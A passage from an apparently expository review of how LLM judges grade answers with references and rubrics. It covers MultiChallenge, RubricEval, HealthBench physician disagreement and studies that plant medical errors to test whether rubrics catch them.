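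References also raised agreement between the judges from 76.6% of verdicts to 81.4%. Researchers often treat such agreement as a sign that a verdict is right and can serve as a gold label, but judges that share a reference can also make the same mistake because of it. If several of them prefer the ordinary fridge note because it looks like the reference, a vote won't correct the error.

The team then used reference-guided judges in training. A version of Llama-3-8B wrote several answers to each of 60,000 instructions, compared them using references from DeepSeek-V3, and learned to prefer its best answers to its worst. It scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, compared with 67.5 when it judged its training answers without references. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B also improved, but gained less on creative tasks than on coding and maths. These scores came from other LLM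 judges, so they aren't independent evidence of quality, but the smaller gain on creative tasks fits the idea that a reference helps most when there are few good ways to answer.

### When the judge answers first

GPT-4o gained little from its own references. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges answer questions from 21 tasks, then use their own answers as references to grade the work of three weaker models. They measured whether a judge that had answered a question correctly was also more likely to grade another model's answer to it correctly. They controlled for whether the graded answer was right, because judges tend to give the verdict "correct" and so grade right answers more accurately, whether or not they can answer the question themselves.

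When judges used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, how well they answered questions was only weakly related to how well they graded, with a partial correlation below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 main results. Self-reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. It then exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 results, so a judge's exam score became a useful guide to how well it would grade.

On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, self-reference beat step-by-step reasoning only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets. When a judge had answered correctly and the other model had not, using its own answer as a reference made the judge much better at noticing the error. Its F1 score was between 0.78 and 0.97 with self-reference, compared with 0.46 to 0.75 with step-by-step reasoning.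 When the judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse, as GPT-4o's did in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

Lin and colleagues also took tasks from creative writing and chat, but each task was to pick the better of two replies, so the only possible answers were A, B or a tie. The judge chose one, then used its choice as the reference for grading another model's choice. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B on writing tasks reached 0.93, as one would expect if the judge mostly repeated its first verdict. The tasks did not require the judge to write a story and then decide whether a different story was just as good.

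Shi and colleagues did test that situation, with an LLMBar prompt in which the judge writes its own output before comparing the two candidates. Compared with LLMBar's plain prompt, the two largest open judges gained 1.6 points and those with 9 billion parameters or fewer gained 0.6, while GPT-4o lost 0.6. The larger gain for the largest open judges fits the finding that self-reference suits competent judges, but GPT-4o's loss doesn't. When a prompt has many good answers, a judge can write an excellent one and still learn little about whether a different one is better or worse.

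### One question for each conversation

When a person writes the rubric, the judge doesn't have to decide what matters. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written rubrics to grade responses in long conversations. The benchmark has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging about 1,200 words, and a model has to answer the final message in each. Different conversations test whether the model still follows an instruction from the first turn, remembers a relevant detail about the user, edits the right version of a document, or stands by a correct statement when the user questions it.

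In one conversation, a man asks for Italian restaurants in Chicago and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. Later he asks for desserts to make for her at home. He doesn't mention the allergy again, but a good answer has to take it into account.

For each conversation, a human rater wrote one yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the final response alone. For the dessert request, it asks whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The judge doesn't need to read the conversation, find the allergy or realise why it is relevant, because the rater has already done all that. The raters also kept the questions within the ability of the models of the time. (The benchmark's rule is that "yes" means a pass, but "yes" to the nut question means a failure, so the scoring has to take account of how each question is phrased.)

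Judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when they had these questions, and 36% of the time when they had only the whole conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that the judges did badly without the questions because they couldn't do the tasks themselves. The best of the six frontier models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed only 41.4% of the conversations.

That low pass rate also explains how agreement on a two-way verdict could fall well below 50%. The team kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it, so most responses were failures. A judge that passed everything would agree with the raters only as often as responses deserved to pass, which was at most 41% for any of the six models. The unaided judges probably passed most responses, because a judge that misses the allergy has little reason to fail a fluent dessert recipe. A judge that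 failed everything would agree with the raters at least 59% of the time. So 93% is a very good result, but the comparison with 36% overstates how far it is above a trivial judge.

A single question can also miss other faults, so a response with nut-free but inedible desserts would pass. This is acceptable if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model remembers user information, but a gold label for the whole response would need more criteria, some of them harder to judge than whether a recipe contains nuts.

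### Judging criterion by criterion

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a much wider range of criteria. They took instructions from existing benchmarks, along with criteria that people had written or checked. One of nine open models answered each instruction, and each test case pairs one response with one criterion.

The dataset is too large for people to label in full, so other models supplied the correct verdicts:

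1. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) graded each response on its whole list of criteria. The team dropped every criterion on which they all agreed.
2. The same four models graded each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the easy set.
3. For the cases still in dispute, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed became the hard set, and the team discarded the rest.

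Two people then labelled a sample of 160 cases and matched the models' labels on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. Pan and colleagues consider this agreement high enough to use the models' labels as ground truth. A judge that always agreed with the people would therefore match only about 85% of the models' labels.

The next table shows selected results on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%.

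| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Part in making the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8 | 79.1 | settled the disputes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0 | 79.5 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9 | 76.9 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9 | 72.5 | none |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3 | 68.2 | none |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 49.7 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 48.4 | one of the first four |

The last column affects how to read the scores. o3 had an advantage because its own verdicts had decided the labels. Claude was at a disadvantage because the hard set contains only cases on which the first four models disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong on every case. Gemini 3 Pro's result is easier to interpret, and it is about as high as the quality of the labels allows. The benchmark can show that GPT-4o is a poor judge of these cases, but not whether Gemini 3 Pro is nearly perfect or shares the mistakes of the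 models that made the labels.

These scores don't give error rates for ordinary grading either, because the two sets together contain about a sixth of the 20,685 criteria that came with the source instructions. On a separate set of cases with human labels, the four models' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. Most of the criteria are easy, which helps explain the gap between these scores and the 93% agreement in MultiChallenge, where the raters deliberately wrote questions that judges could answer. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on RubricEval's easy set.

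Judges did better when they graded one criterion at a time than when they graded the whole list at once. On a mixture of easy and hard cases, with reasoning allowed, balanced accuracy rose from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's gain is inflated because every label in the easy set was by construction the verdict GPT-4.1 gave when it graded that criterion separately. On the hard set, the gains were 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1. Grading criteria separately also takes more calls to the judge, ten for a list of ten.

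Even with the better method, the choice of judge changes the score. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges graded whole lists without reasoning, the share of criteria met was 55% according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. When they reasoned and graded each criterion separately, the three shares ranged from 62% to 74%. A team using these grades as gold labels could therefore change a model's score by 12 points just by switching judges.

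### Which criteria judges get wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 kinds and identified five on which most judges do poorly. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Kind | Example | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 kinds | | 86.2 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 71.2 |
| Role or persona | Sounds like a very shy 11-year-old girl | 81.6 | 77.6 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
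| Quality | Every sentence has a clear meaning | 83.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Topic | Four questions are about Greek mythology | 83.5 | 78.4 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Task completion | Replaces a given phrase everywhere | 86.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| Format | Has the layout of a video script | 86.1 | 84.9 | 75.9 | 66.8 |

The weakness is clearest for persona, quality and topic, where three of the four judges were about 3 to 6 points less accurate than they were overall. These criteria leave room for interpretation. For example, two people might disagree about how shy an 11-year-old should sound. There is weaker evidence that judges do poorly on format. Pan and colleagues compared each kind of criterion with related kinds, and o3-mini did better on format than it did overall.

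Accuracy often varies more between judges than between kinds of criteria. On criteria about order, such as whether a list runs from the oldest book to the newest, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. The reported scores don't separate wrong passes from wrong failures, or show whether a judge makes more errors on some models' responses than on others'.

A rubric for the fridge note would start with the three constraints. The obituary meets all three and the ordinary note meets two, so the obituary scores higher, even though it is less like a typical note. A program can count the words and search for "please", as in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check. The judge only has to decide whether the note mentions the Friday cleaning.

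But the sentence "The cleaners empty the fridge every Friday" also gets full marks, although it doesn't tell anyone to label anything. The writer of the rubric has to notice this and add a criterion for the task itself. If the note should also sound as though the office manager wrote it, the rubric needs a persona criterion, which judges are more likely to get wrong. The obituary's joke earns no points unless the rubric rewards humour. A model that writes a funnier, more memorable note than the reference gets the same score as one that only meets the requirements.

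## Physician-written rubrics in HealthBench and the limit set by physician disagreement

Writing a rubric for a question about chest pain requires knowing what a safe answer contains, so OpenAI had 262 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, the medical benchmark it published in May 2025. Each HealthBench conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare HealthBench with their own Chinese benchmark and note that models generated most of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and that the median conversation has 11 criteria.

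Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*, where they used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

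### From verdicts to a score

OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, grades one criterion at a time and briefly explains each verdict. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of the benchmark, reproduce the prompt. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them, although it needn't include every example in a list that begins with "such as". OpenAI's code prints the points in front of the criterion, so the judge can see whether it is looking for a merit or a fault. (Pombal and colleagues describe the judge as not seeing the points.)

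A program then computes the score for the conversation:

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth +10, +5 and +5 points, and a fourth that subtracts 8 points for a fault. The maximum is 20 points. A reply that meets the first two criteria but commits the fault gets 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points and scores 7/20 = 0.35. If the judge overlooks the fault, the same reply scores 15/20 = 0.75. A reply that only commits the fault scores −8/20 = −0.4. HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1.

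A judge biased against marking criteria as "met" will lower scores on criteria that describe merits and raise them on criteria that describe faults. The first effect is usually larger, because about 70% of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used describe merits.

### What the physicians checked

OpenAI also released a meta-evaluation dataset of physician verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that it contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 when scored against the physicians' verdicts, while a judge that always wrote "met" would get about 0.44.

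Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on a random sample of 3,000 cases. GPT-4.1, the judge, scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. By this measure, the judge agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

All of these cases come from only 34 criteria, which OpenAI reuses across many conversations. One of them is that the reply contains no factually incorrect information. Most of the benchmark's criteria were each written for a single conversation, and the meta-evaluation contains no physician verdicts on those. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were of this kind. GPT-4.1 graded them all, and the team, which had no clinical training, relied on OpenAI's validation.

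On accuracy and completeness, Google's overviews met 91% of the shared criteria but 43% of the question-specific ones. We therefore can't assume that the judge's macro F1 on the shared criteria also applies to the question-specific ones.

The question-specific criteria could be easier to judge, because they state the relevant fact. Checking whether a reply says that antibiotics don't treat viral infections takes little medical knowledge, but certifying that a whole reply contains no errors takes a lot. Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest this. GPT-4.1 found no factual errors in 93.4% of the overviews it checked with the general criterion. Yet the same judge found that 28% of the overviews that passed contained a specific claim that physicians had listed as inaccurate or potentially harmful. Some of those claims may be harmful without being false, but GPT-4.1 probably also missed errors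 that it could recognise once a physician had described them.

However, question-specific criteria often require several details, and a reply may give only some of them or merely imply them. Testing how well the judge handles these cases needs physician verdicts on such criteria. The Japanese and Chinese studies below collected some such verdicts.

### Where physicians disagree

Physicians gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of the cases in OpenAI's data, a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.36. Since 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements are one-to-one ties, with no majority to settle them.

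Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the variation in the verdicts comes from. They fitted a statistical model that gives each physician a level of leniency and each criterion a level of difficulty, and measured how much of the variation each explains:

| Source | Share of the variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

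Physicians differ little in overall strictness. When the researchers dropped the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria differ more in how often replies meet them, but the criterion explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether two physicians disagree. Removing a few badly worded criteria would therefore not resolve the disagreement.

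Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in the physicians' judgement by attributing the remaining 81.8% of the variance to it. Their model has no term for the reply itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies, such as whether a reply mentions the risk of bleeding. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. With two graders per case, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 60 of the 82 percentage points reflect disagreement over the same reply, and about 22 reflect differences between replies.

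Physicians disagreed mostly over middling replies and tended to agree on clearly good ones. Part of this result is true by definition, because the researchers measured quality by how often physicians passed a reply. If two physicians split, the pass rate is 50%, which makes the reply middling. When the researchers measured quality without each case's own verdicts, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

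In a separate exercise, physicians tagged some HealthBench conversations as lacking information that the user could have supplied, and others as involving a question that medicine itself leaves open. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases in the first group, 13.4% in the second, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Apparently physicians can agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question. But if a user asks about ibuprofen without giving a dose or mentioning other medicines, one physician may accept a general warning while another wants a follow-up question first.

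Benchmark writers could probably reduce disagreement somewhat by filling in such gaps, but these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The researchers also found no good way to predict which cases physicians would dispute. Their best predictor based on features such as length and wording scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so a benchmark team couldn't use it to decide which cases need a third physician.

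No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many disputes reflect settled differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who had diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's graders were similarly inconsistent, adding graders would average out much of the noise. If they instead disagree about what a good reply should contain, adding graders would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't produce a single right verdict.

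### Whether yes-or-no criteria help

Researchers at Google tested whether raters are more consistent when rating-scale questions are broken into many narrower yes-or-no questions (Metwally and McDuff, 2025, *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*). The raters graded replies about diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and they agreed with each other significantly more when they used the yes-or-no questions.

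The longer list was too slow to fill in by hand, so the team kept only the questions relevant to each reply. Raters then took about half as long as they did with the rating scales, and agreement stayed high. Gemini could identify the relevant questions automatically with 77% accuracy, which was enough to preserve the gain in agreement.

The team also tested whether each format could detect worse replies. A model answered questions using health data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, then answered them again with important measurements left out and an instruction to ignore personal data. An automated judge consistently scored the second set lower when it used yes-or-no questions, while its rating-scale scores showed a smaller, less consistent drop. This favours the yes-or-no format, but the worse replies lacked personal data, which narrow questions can easily check for. A subtle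 reasoning error would be a harder test.

HealthBench uses yes-or-no verdicts, and its physicians still disagree on more than a fifth of cases, so using such verdicts can remove only part of the disagreement.

### How much disagreement limits the judge's score

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement rather than a weakness of the judge. Disagreement does limit the score a judge can reach, but that limit is well above 0.709.

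If two physicians graded each of 1,000 cases, with a disagreement rate of 22.5% and 77% of verdicts "met", both would say "met" on about 657 cases, both would say "not met" on about 118, and they would split on 225. Comparing the physicians with each other gives a macro F1 of 0.68, which matches the 0.681 that Agnoli and colleagues measured. A judge that gave the physicians' verdict whenever they agreed and flipped a coin on the rest would match 89% of individual physician verdicts and have a macro F1 of about 0.84.

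GPT-4.1 is well below that. If it marked criteria as met about as often as the physicians did, it must have contradicted both physicians in roughly one in eight of the cases where they agreed. Another physician would probably have done so about as often, so GPT-4.1 may still be as good as a typical member of the panel. But physician disagreement can't account for those errors, and a better judge could make fewer of them.

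### Agreement at the human level

A judge that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other is a reasonable replacement for one physician, if the developer would have accepted that physician's grades. But one physician's verdict isn't a gold label either, because when two physicians disagree and there is a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers normally treat a verdict as gold only after several experts have agreed on it or discussed their differences.

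A panel's leanings also largely cancel out over thousands of cases, because some physicians are a little stricter than others. A single judge leans the same way every time, and an agreement score can hide this.

*ClinConsensus* shows how large this effect can be. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria and no penalties. Two separate groups of physicians graded replies from 11 models to 250 of the cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. The groups' verdicts had an average macro F1 of 0.772 with each other. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main judge, came close to that level of agreement, averaging 0.759 against the two groups, but it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Using GPT-5.1 instead of either group would therefore lower a model's score by 14 to 17 points on average, whereas the two groups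 differed by about 3.

Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly because it is strict, which makes the scores conservative. If it were equally strict with every model, the ranking would stay the same. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts and used it as a second judge for the whole benchmark. The two judges agreed on only two of the top three models and four of the top five. Neither ranking comes from physicians, so the comparison can't show which judge is right, but it does show that which models rank highest depends partly on the judge.

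The trained judge agreed with the physicians (macro F1 of 0.826) more than they agreed with each other. Even before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.777, higher than the much larger GPT-5.1. The judge was trained on replies from 12 models and tested on replies from 11 others, but the physicians had graded all 23 models on the same 250 cases. The training data therefore probably included many of the test criteria, paired with other models' replies, so the judge could be less accurate on new cases.

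The physicians' agreement with each other also varied with the model they were grading. Their macro F1 was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low agreement to plausible replies that left important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Different physicians graded different models, which may explain part of the gap. If it doesn't explain all of it, physician labels are noisier for some models than for others.

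### The Japanese test

Hisada and colleagues collected physician verdicts on the kind of criteria that OpenAI's meta-evaluation leaves out. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese medicine, and two physicians graded one model's reply to each conversation. The project's physicians and researchers then settled the disagreements, producing a gold set of 997 verdicts from 77 conversations.

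Before that discussion, the two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, close to the 77.5% in HealthBench. Their macro F1 was 0.756, higher than the 0.681 in the English data mainly because "met" and "not met" were about equally common in the Japanese set. Hisada and colleagues tested nine judge settings against the settled verdicts. The table shows five of these settings, with the average error in each one's score for a whole conversation.

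| Judge | Macro F1 against gold | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.22 |

All nine settings scored above the physicians' 0.756, but the comparison favors the judges. Each judge was compared with a settled verdict, so only its own mistakes could lower its score, whereas the physicians were compared with each other, so mistakes by either could lower theirs. Two graders who are each right 86% of the time, and who make mistakes independently, agree only 76% of the time. Against the settled verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though their own verdicts had helped determine the settled ones. The best judge was thus about as accurate as the less accurate physician,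 and GPT-6.1-Sol was clearly worse than both physicians.

Every judge was also too strict. GPT-6.1-Sol scored the average reply 22 points out of 100 lower than the physicians' settled verdicts did, even though its macro F1 was higher than the macro F1 between physicians. The best judge was only 5 points too low. When the best judge graded the same reply twice with the same wording, it changed its verdict on 7.3% of criteria, so some of its errors are random and repeated grading would reduce them.

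In a smaller English check on 412 cases that overlapped with OpenAI's physician data, the judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the 0.728 that physicians scored with each other. In Agnoli and colleagues' English sample, the judges had scored slightly higher than the physicians.

### Faults in the rubrics themselves

A judge could follow a rubric perfectly and still give the wrong grade if the rubric is wrong. Hisada and colleagues' reviewers flagged 67 problems while checking about 1,020 criteria, and traced roughly a third of the problems to the original HealthBench rubrics. In a conversation about an antidepressant, one criterion deducts 10 points for recommending a change to the dosing schedule without consulting a psychiatrist, while another gives 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses. The researchers blame the practice of merging criteria from several physicians without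 reconciling them.

Another criterion has the wrong sign: it takes away 8 points for telling the user how to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and keep the patient safe. Elsewhere, a rubric rewards a piece of advice and also penalises its absence, so a reply that leaves it out is marked down twice. One criterion breaks off mid-sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like."

Some criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. For a conversation about chest pain, originally in Portuguese, the rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues first translated the rubric into Japanese without adapting it, then had 18 models answer the question three times each. None of the 54 replies earned the points, but 48 of them did when the criterion was changed to Japan's number, 119. One reply by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with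 the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. The ranking of the models across the benchmark stayed much the same, so a team that looked only at the ranking would hardly have noticed the problem.

A good reply can also miss many criteria in a rubric that has no such faults. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own replies to 285 of the Chinese cases, other physicians judged that these replies met only 34% of the criteria on average. The physicians who wrote them may have been brief or left out obvious steps, and 80 of the 135 physicians in the project's writing and grading pool were still residents. Even so, a rubric that a typical physician's reply mostly fails is closer to a list of everything worth saying than to a standard for acceptable care. A rubric can also omit an error its writers didn't expect, and then neither the judge nor a physician grading by the same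 criteria can record it.

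## Medical errors planted in answers to see whether rubrics catch them

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which errors rubrics miss by planting medical errors in a model's answers and checking whether the scores fell.

### One answer with and without an error

The team used HealthBench and two other benchmarks that grade with rubrics: HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks from clinicians' work, and LiveMedBench, which collects real cases from the internet. The procedure has six steps:

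1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from the benchmark.
2. Two other models separately decide which of 13 types of error the answer could carry. An answer that names no drug, for example, can't carry a wrong dose. A type goes forward only if both models agree.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite plants one error of that type and leaves the rest of the answer alone. It never sees the rubric.
4. A program checks the size of the edit. A wrong dose may replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words).
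5. GPT-5.6 Luna checks that the altered answer reads naturally and contains exactly one error, of the right type, that could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. An answer that fails either check gets one more attempt.
6. The benchmark's usual judge grades the original and the altered answer separately, on the rubric for that question.

Some of the 13 error types change a fact, such as a dose, a diagnosis, a treatment or the threshold for acting on a test result. Others leave out a necessary step, make a problem sound more or less urgent than it is, or add something false, such as an invented study.

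In an example from the team's prompts, a woman has a blood clot after knee surgery, and the answer recommends three months of a blood thinner. The altered answer recommends three weeks, so she would stop taking it when another clot is most likely. It changes both mentions of the duration, since a contradiction would reveal the error.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked whether such errors matter. Two of them looked at each of 117 HealthBench pairs, with the changed words highlighted. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, advice to give a child acetaminophen or ibuprofen for an ear infection was changed to recommend aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome in children.

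Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose, a wrong threshold or too little urgency considered it significant. The two reviewers agreed on only 13 of the 36 pairs with invented evidence, overconfidence, added diagnoses or needless urgency. For example, one altered answer credited a correct figure about hair transplants to a registry study that doesn't exist. A doctor thought this might sway the patient's decision, while a physiotherapist thought it would change nothing. Each error type had only nine pairs, so the figures for single types are rough.

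### Counting wins, ties and losses

A pair counts as a win if the original scores higher than the altered answer, a loss if it scores lower, and a tie if the scores are equal. Farrow and colleagues summarise the outcomes as a paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

If ten pairs produce three wins, six ties and one loss, the paired AUROC is (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6, counting each tie as half a win. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1. One that scored at random would get about 0.5, and one that tied every pair would get exactly 0.5. Six wins and four losses would also give 0.6, so the numbers of wins, ties and losses need to be reported alongside the AUROC.

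| Benchmark | Pairs | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. HealthBench did best, with results close to the ten-pair example, and HealthBench Professional was barely better than chance.

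Adding an error shouldn't improve an answer, so many of the losses are probably noise. When the team graded the HealthBench pairs again with the same judge, 13% of the outcomes changed. HealthBench has about 11 criteria per question, and a single changed verdict is usually enough to break a tie. If all the losses are noise, and noise is equally likely to produce a win, then about 11 of the 31 percentage points of wins are also noise, and the rubric caught the error in only about one HealthBench pair in five.

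HealthBench Professional has just over two criteria per question, which leaves few that could catch an error. Some clinical criteria also combine several requirements, a fault that *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines.

### Why wrong doses and added diagnoses escape

The next table compares twelve error types on HealthBench. It omits a thirteenth, failing to ask for missing information, which had only six pairs. The second column gives the share of reviews in which the reviewer judged the error significant. The third gives the share of altered answers for which, by majority vote of three models, no question-specific criterion concerned the altered content.

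| Planted error | Judged significant | No relevant criterion | Ties | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 24% | 23.6% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 34.0% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 38.7% | 0.761 |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 47% | 41.8% | 0.675 |
| Omitted step | 94% | 35% | 55.8% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 56.0% | 0.593 |
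| Overgeneralised claim | 67% | 64% | 69.7% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 68.5% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 72.6% | 0.541 |
| Added diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 66.8% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 71.9% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 65.6% | 0.516 |

The rubrics miss significant errors as well as trivial ones. Reviewers unanimously considered wrong doses and thresholds significant, yet the rubrics barely detected them. Excluding the four error types on which reviewers disagreed raises the AUROC only to about 0.62.

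A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain knows that a good answer should tell the patient to seek urgent care, so the rubric usually catches answers that lack urgency. To catch a wrong dose, the physician would have to guess which drugs an answer might mention and state the right dose for each. A criterion that rewards recommending paracetamol is still met by an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose.

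Added errors are even harder to anticipate, because an answer could include any number of false diagnoses or invented studies. Most criteria also check that something is present. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria this way, and only 22.5% as requiring something to be absent. If an answer correctly identifies pneumonia but adds a lung disease the patient doesn't have, it still meets a criterion that requires a diagnosis of pneumonia.

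HealthBench's shared criteria, such as the one against factual errors, could in principle catch any false statement, but they don't identify the false statement for the judge. Farrow and colleagues calculated a paired AUROC for individual criteria, counting a win when the original answer did better on that criterion. The AUROC was 0.61 for question-specific criteria and 0.54 for shared ones.

The AUROC of 0.61 covers only the 8% of question-specific criteria that concerned the altered content. The rest had an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as chance, as expected for criteria unrelated to the error. The average over all the question-specific criteria would be only about 0.52. A question-specific criterion therefore helps to catch an error if it concerns the altered content.

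Longer rubrics didn't solve this. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but more losses as well as more wins. The AUROC was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics, 0.638 for medium-length ones and 0.597 for the longest.

### What the judge misses

Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on what rubrics catch. The pattern in the table supports this, but 0.61 is still low for criteria that concern the altered content, since wins exceeded losses by only about 22 percentage points.

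Some of the remaining ties would occur even if the judge graded every criterion correctly. Nobody had checked that o3's original answers were free of errors, and they earned only about 61% of the available points. If the original answer already failed a criterion, a new error can't lower its score on that criterion. A criterion may also cover the drug involved but not the detail that changed.

In other cases, the judge may not have applied the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, unrelated to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study) tested this by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the replies the same. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's. Not every verdict should have changed, because a reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both a criterion that asks it to recommend them and one that asks it to advise against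 them. The result also may not hold for stronger judges. Still, it suggests that a judge may not follow a criterion even when the criterion is clear.

Farrow and colleagues had three judges grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by DeepSeek-V3.2, to see how much the choice of judge mattered. The AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better judge helped somewhat, but none scored the original answer above the altered one in more than 41% of pairs, so most errors did not lower the score.

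Added diagnoses were an exception. Gemini scored 0.780 on these and GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 with the same rubrics. There were only 41 such pairs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A knowledgeable judge can still penalise a false diagnosis that the rubrics rarely mention, perhaps through a shared criterion. Wrong thresholds showed no such improvement, with all three judges scoring between 0.53 and 0.55.

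### Specific criteria and weaker judges

Farrow and colleagues also ran a controlled test that varied the rubric and the judge but kept the errors the same. It used *MedHallu* (2025), a set of 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a model. The questions and correct answers come from the abstracts of medical papers. The false answers labelled "hard" are those that a panel of models failed to detect, and they tend to be closer in meaning to the correct answers.

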